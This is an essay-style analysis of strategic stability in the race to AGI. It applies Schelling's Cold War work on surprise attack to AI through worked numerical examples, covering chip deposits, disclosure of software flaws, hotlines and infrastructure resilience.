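Governments can give themselves more time to decide in a crisis. They can also reduce what either side would gain by surprise, make a coming shift in power smaller or less frightening, or get rid of a short-lived capability. A measure that helps in one of these ways can do harm in another way. Extra time, for example, calms a state that fears an attack but hurts one whose lead is running out.

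### Lowering the gain from surprise

In Schelling's model, a side's critical risk rises if it would gain less from a surprise attack or lose less by suffering one. Suppose the neighbour in the quarrel over the strait knows about the radar flaw and puts its aircraft in concrete shelters. If the shelters cut the holder's gain from a surprise attack from 0.9 to 0.6, the holder's critical risk rises from 17 to 44 per cent. If they also cut the neighbour's loss from 0.9 to 0.6, the neighbour's critical risk rises from 36 to 45 per cent. Only the neighbour pays for the shelters, but both states now need stronger evidence that the other is about to attack before they strike.

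Schelling concluded that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons rather than people. A missile that can hit only cities gives its owner no reason to fire first, because the enemy's missiles would survive, whereas one accurate enough to destroy other missiles is most useful to the side that fires first. He therefore wanted each superpower to have submarines that the other could not find. The US Navy had to keep looking for a way to detect submarines, in case the Soviets discovered a method first, but Schelling hoped that none existed.

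Having fewer weapons is not always safer either. Suppose each side needs 100 surviving missiles to deter the other, and each missile fired has an even chance of destroying one on the ground.

| Missiles on each side | Missiles an attacker must fire to leave its victim with 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 800 |
| 800 | 2,400 |

If a treaty allows 200 missiles each, either side can fire enough without cheating. If it allows 800, a cheat has to build and hide another 1,600. But this holds only while each missile carries one warhead. In 1970 the United States began to deploy the Minuteman III, which carried three, so 800 of them would carry 2,400. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, had warned that such agreements go out of date quickly. A satellite that both sides welcome for its warnings may turn out a year later to be good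 for finding targets.

Better warning also reduces the gain from surprise, but a state must then decide whether to act on an alarm that may be false. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) described a state that can launch its missiles within fifteen minutes of an alarm. It can launch and perhaps start a war by mistake, or wait and perhaps lose its missiles. A state whose missiles would survive an attack can wait, so its rival has less reason to fear a hasty launch. Bombers kept in the air may have more accidents than bombers on the ground, but a government with some of its force safely airborne is less likely to go to war over an accident.

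Schelling also suggested that each side could visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack or help improve the other's warning system, and that the richer side might pay for the poorer side's improvements. These measures involve equipment, which both sides can see. The two governments could not enforce an agreement to be slower to believe alarms, because neither can see what standard of proof the other's officials will apply. The holder in the strait example could move its bombers to bases an hour further away or give its neighbour a live view of its runways.

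Ten countries, including the superpowers, met in Geneva in November 1958 to negotiate about surprise attack. Three years earlier, President Eisenhower had proposed that the superpowers let each other photograph their territory from the air. Western delegates wanted a technical study of how to watch missiles, bombers and submarines. Soviet delegates wanted to combine inspection with troop cuts in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The talks ended after almost six weeks without agreement even on an agenda.

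Inspection can also help an attacker. Schelling recalled that high winds had once disabled a very large share of the B-36 bombers, then America's main nuclear force. Soviet inspectors at the bases could have told Moscow when it was safe to attack.

Making both sides' forces safe from a first strike might also make smaller wars more likely. The United States deterred attacks on its allies partly by threatening a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, and that threat would be hard to believe if the Soviets could always reply in kind. Schelling accepted that the threat of an unlimited strike would become less effective, but he thought the threat of limited retaliation would become more effective, because the side being hit would be less likely to mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to disarm it. He thought such an exchange would still be dangerous, but less suicidal than all-out war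 and so more believable as a threat.

A state can protect its own forces without an agreement or anyone's trust. For example, it can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists this isolation as one reason even an early superintelligence might struggle to disarm a state.

### Making the coming shift smaller or less feared

Shelters do little for a state that expects to be much weaker than its rival next year. It needs a reason to believe that the rival will not exploit its new strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains why a leader in AI would find it hard to give that assurance. The leader might gain far more from breaking a promise than it would lose from any penalty available today. Its aims might also change, because a new government takes office or power changes the people who hold it.

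A leader could not prove its peaceful intent by making a sacrifice to reassure its rival. Suppose a war now would leave the leader 4 units worse off. A leader with no wish to dominate would give up as much as 4 units to avoid the war. A leader that expects to gain 10 units by dominating its rival later would give up as much as 14. An aggressive leader would match any sacrifice a peaceful one would make, so the rival could not tell them apart.

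A more promising measure is a deposit that the leader loses only if it breaks its word. If the deposit is 12, even the aggressive leader would be 2 worse off dominating its rival than keeping its promise, so the rival does not need to know which kind of leader it faces. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

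The deposit of chips would have to be enormous, because AI might make the leader so rich that losing them would barely hurt it. A leader strong enough to overrun its rival might also be able to take the chips back by force. To do that, it would have to attack the rival and the host at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

The leader could also build weapons with locks that prevent their use in a first strike. A missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace needs only a reliable reading of its location. Allowing a missile to fire only in reply to an attack requires a reliable way to detect one, and both the leader and the rival would have reasons to feed the system false information. With either type of lock, the rival would worry that the leader had other weapons without it.

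Automatic punishment has a partial precedent. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and in September 2025 they did return. But those sanctions were imposed by powerful states on a weaker one. A state with sole control of AGI might be able to ignore the penalty, and its voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country gained from it.

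Still, a promise may help without being fully convincing. When war costs each side a tenth of the prize, a state whose chance of winning would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 attacks if it thinks the fall is at least 67 per cent likely. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that its rival will gain a monopoly on AGI and 90 per cent sure that the rival would exploit it. It then sees an 81 per cent chance of the fall, and it attacks. If the rival's deposits and promises reduce the expected chance of exploitation to 70 per cent, the chance of the fall drops to 63 per cent, and the state waits. The promise also has to last only until the state catches up, which may take months rather than decades.

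These measures reassure the state that is behind. They do much less for the state that holds a monopoly, because it fears what will happen after its rival catches up. Burdette and Demelash thought the holder was the more likely attacker. The holder needs a promise from its rival, and the rival has the same difficulty making one.

Sharing the benefits of AI would make peace more valuable to the state that is behind. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists such rewards, including agreements to share technology, as one of three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects, alongside protection and the threat of retaliation. Access to the leader's servers is only a promise, because the leader can switch it off at any time, but the leader cannot take back a model that its rival has downloaded.

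Sharing can remove the incentive to attack without making the two sides equal. In the example above, the state that is behind stops wanting to attack once it expects about a 0.24 chance of winning next year instead of 0.1. Even so, the leader would have to strengthen a rival that might become hostile. *Demonstrating Restraint* answers a similar objection to its own proposals by arguing that the leader would be acting in its own interest, since even a war it won would probably do it great harm.

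Two states could instead try to stay roughly level, so that neither expects a large shift in power. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States invests enough to avoid falling decisively behind. This relies less on force than does the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described.

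Rough parity can be dangerous, however, if a small lead is enough to win, as in the laboratory game with rockets. Schelling thought that a small lead mattered more when both sides had few weapons. He thought America responded calmly to the first Soviet satellite, Sputnik, because it felt its existing forces were too strong for any single Soviet achievement to upset the balance. Parity in AI is therefore much safer between states that already have secure nuclear forces.

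Neither side could easily check that the other was keeping to parity. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to examine each state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running on separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from rich markets. A rival could then see where the military systems were, but not how good they were. A general-purpose model could also still help to design weapons.

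Parity would also fail if one sudden advance put a state far ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that a single profound threshold would change its conclusions, though it predicts gradual and uneven progress.

### Giving up the short-lived capability

The state that knows about the radar flaw could end its own advantage by telling its neighbour about it. The disclosure would be easier to believe than a promise not to strike, because the neighbour can repair its radars and test them.

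Suppose, using the figures from Schelling's model, that the holder again sees a 20 per cent chance that its neighbour will attack. Striking with the flaw is worth 0.72 to the holder if the flaw stays secret, and nothing if the neighbour learns of it and strikes too. If the holder discloses the flaw, both sides wait, which is worth 0.70 to the holder. Disclosing therefore gives up at most 0.02, and is the better choice if the chance of a leak is more than about 3 per cent.

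The holder gives up more by disclosing the flaw if it expects worse terms next year. If it values peace at 0.8 instead of 1, disclosure is worth 0.54, and the chance of a leak has to be above 25 per cent. The holder also loses the chance to spy through the flaw, and its neighbour may learn how it searches for other flaws.

The neighbour would be most dangerous between hearing of the flaw and repairing it, because it would know that it was exposed. The holder should therefore supply a repair along with the news, and do so in quiet times rather than during a crisis.

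Governments regularly have to choose between keeping a software flaw secret for their own use and disclosing it so that it can be repaired. The US National Security Agency had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years when it learned that someone had stolen its exploit. It told Microsoft, which issued a repair in March 2017. In May, a worm called WannaCry used the stolen exploit to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the repair. Earlier disclosure would have given the hospitals more time to install it, though some would probably still have been slow to do so.

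Critics can reasonably object that a state which discloses software flaws gives up weapons that its rivals may keep. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, which could let Chinese agencies exploit them before a repair is ready. Disclosure is less one-sided when both countries use the same software, because a repair also disables any exploit the rival has built for that flaw. In Axelrod and Iliev's evidence, the overlap between the flaws that rivals find was small, but it should grow if AI lets every agency find most existing flaws.

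An AI developer can do something similar on a larger scale by giving a new model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The choice of defenders determines which windows of advantage close, and Project Glasswing left out Chinese firms. Giving those firms access would let them repair their own software, but it would also let them build exploits. The developer could instead search widely used Chinese software itself and report the flaws, but the firms would have to trust that it had reported all of them.

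A large repair campaign also lowers the persistence of every exploit, which gives holders a reason to use their exploits soon. Mosk's data show no large rush to do so, but governments were not facing a major crisis over the software the Glasswing firms were repairing.

Disclosure can end some kinds of lead. A state that could pick out its rival's mobile launchers in satellite images could tell the rival, which would then hide them differently. But a general lead in AI consists of models, chips and skilled people, and even a state that published its best model would keep most of the chips.

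### Gaining time

Schelling wrote that decisions, not accidents, cause war, so a false alarm is much less dangerous if leaders can find out what caused it before they have to act. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow.

The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline during the war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

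A reassuring message proves little by itself, because a state planning a surprise attack could send the same one. Japanese envoys were still holding talks in Washington while Japan's carriers sailed towards Pearl Harbor. Schelling therefore suggested keeping some Soviet observers at strategic points in the United States, ready to look at whatever the Americans wanted to show them and report home at once. Unlike inspectors looking for violations, who have to find what their hosts are hiding, these observers would have their hosts' help in establishing the truth.

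Suppose a radar trace raises a state's estimate of the chance of an attack from 10 to 53 per cent. The state's observers then report that the other side's bombers are still parked. If that report is ten times as likely when no attack is under way as when one is, the estimate falls back to 10 per cent. The report would be much less reassuring if the other side could also attack with missiles or through computer networks.

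Two sides on high alert cannot stay there for long, because crews tire and aircraft run out of fuel, but whichever stands down first is exposed. Schelling wanted the two governments to work out in advance how they could stand down together. He thought that after a very close call they might accept inspections they would normally refuse, but only if someone had already prepared the plans, equipment and staff.

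The holder of a fading advantage loses some of it while negotiating. In the strait example, a month of talks uses up a sixth of the window. The holder can accept a pause more easily if the pause also stops its advantage from fading. The neighbour could leave its new radars in their crates during the talks while the holder kept its bombers at distant bases, with observers checking both. This would not work if the neighbour could end the advantage with a software repair installed unseen.

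AI could shorten the time available to decide if governments let it respond to warnings. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The best-known example in support of human control is from the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

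Neither government can check whether the other is keeping such a pledge. A leader with five minutes to decide might also approve whatever a computer recommends. Human control is much more useful to a state whose forces would survive an attack, because its leader can doubt the warning without risking the loss of those forces.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply Cold War lessons to the race for AGI. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

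*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes that the United States disperse, hide, duplicate and defend its AI facilities, and prepare power grids and other essential services to keep working after an attack. Protection matters especially because, as Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, a state cannot easily threaten to retaliate for sabotage when it may not know who was responsible.

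Resilience costs money and could slow a state down in a race, but it might also help the state compete. In some of the scenarios in Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), even modest advantages in resilience could grow over time into a decisive competitive lead. Those scenarios concern the costs of AI risks in general, however, so they are little help in judging whether slowing down would be too risky for a state that feared its rival was months from AGI.

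A harder problem is that a submarine with inaccurate missiles is useful mainly for retaliation, whereas a well-protected data centre can also design weapons and plan attacks. If the leader hardened its data centres, its rival would lose the option of sabotage and might act before the work was finished. Protecting hospitals, water supplies and power grids is less likely to alarm a rival, though it could still cause some suspicion. Schelling thought that the United States had avoided a large civil-defence programme partly for fear of starting a race with the Soviet Union. But a power grid that works after a cyberattack gives the attacker less reason to strike first and the victim more time to decide how to respond.
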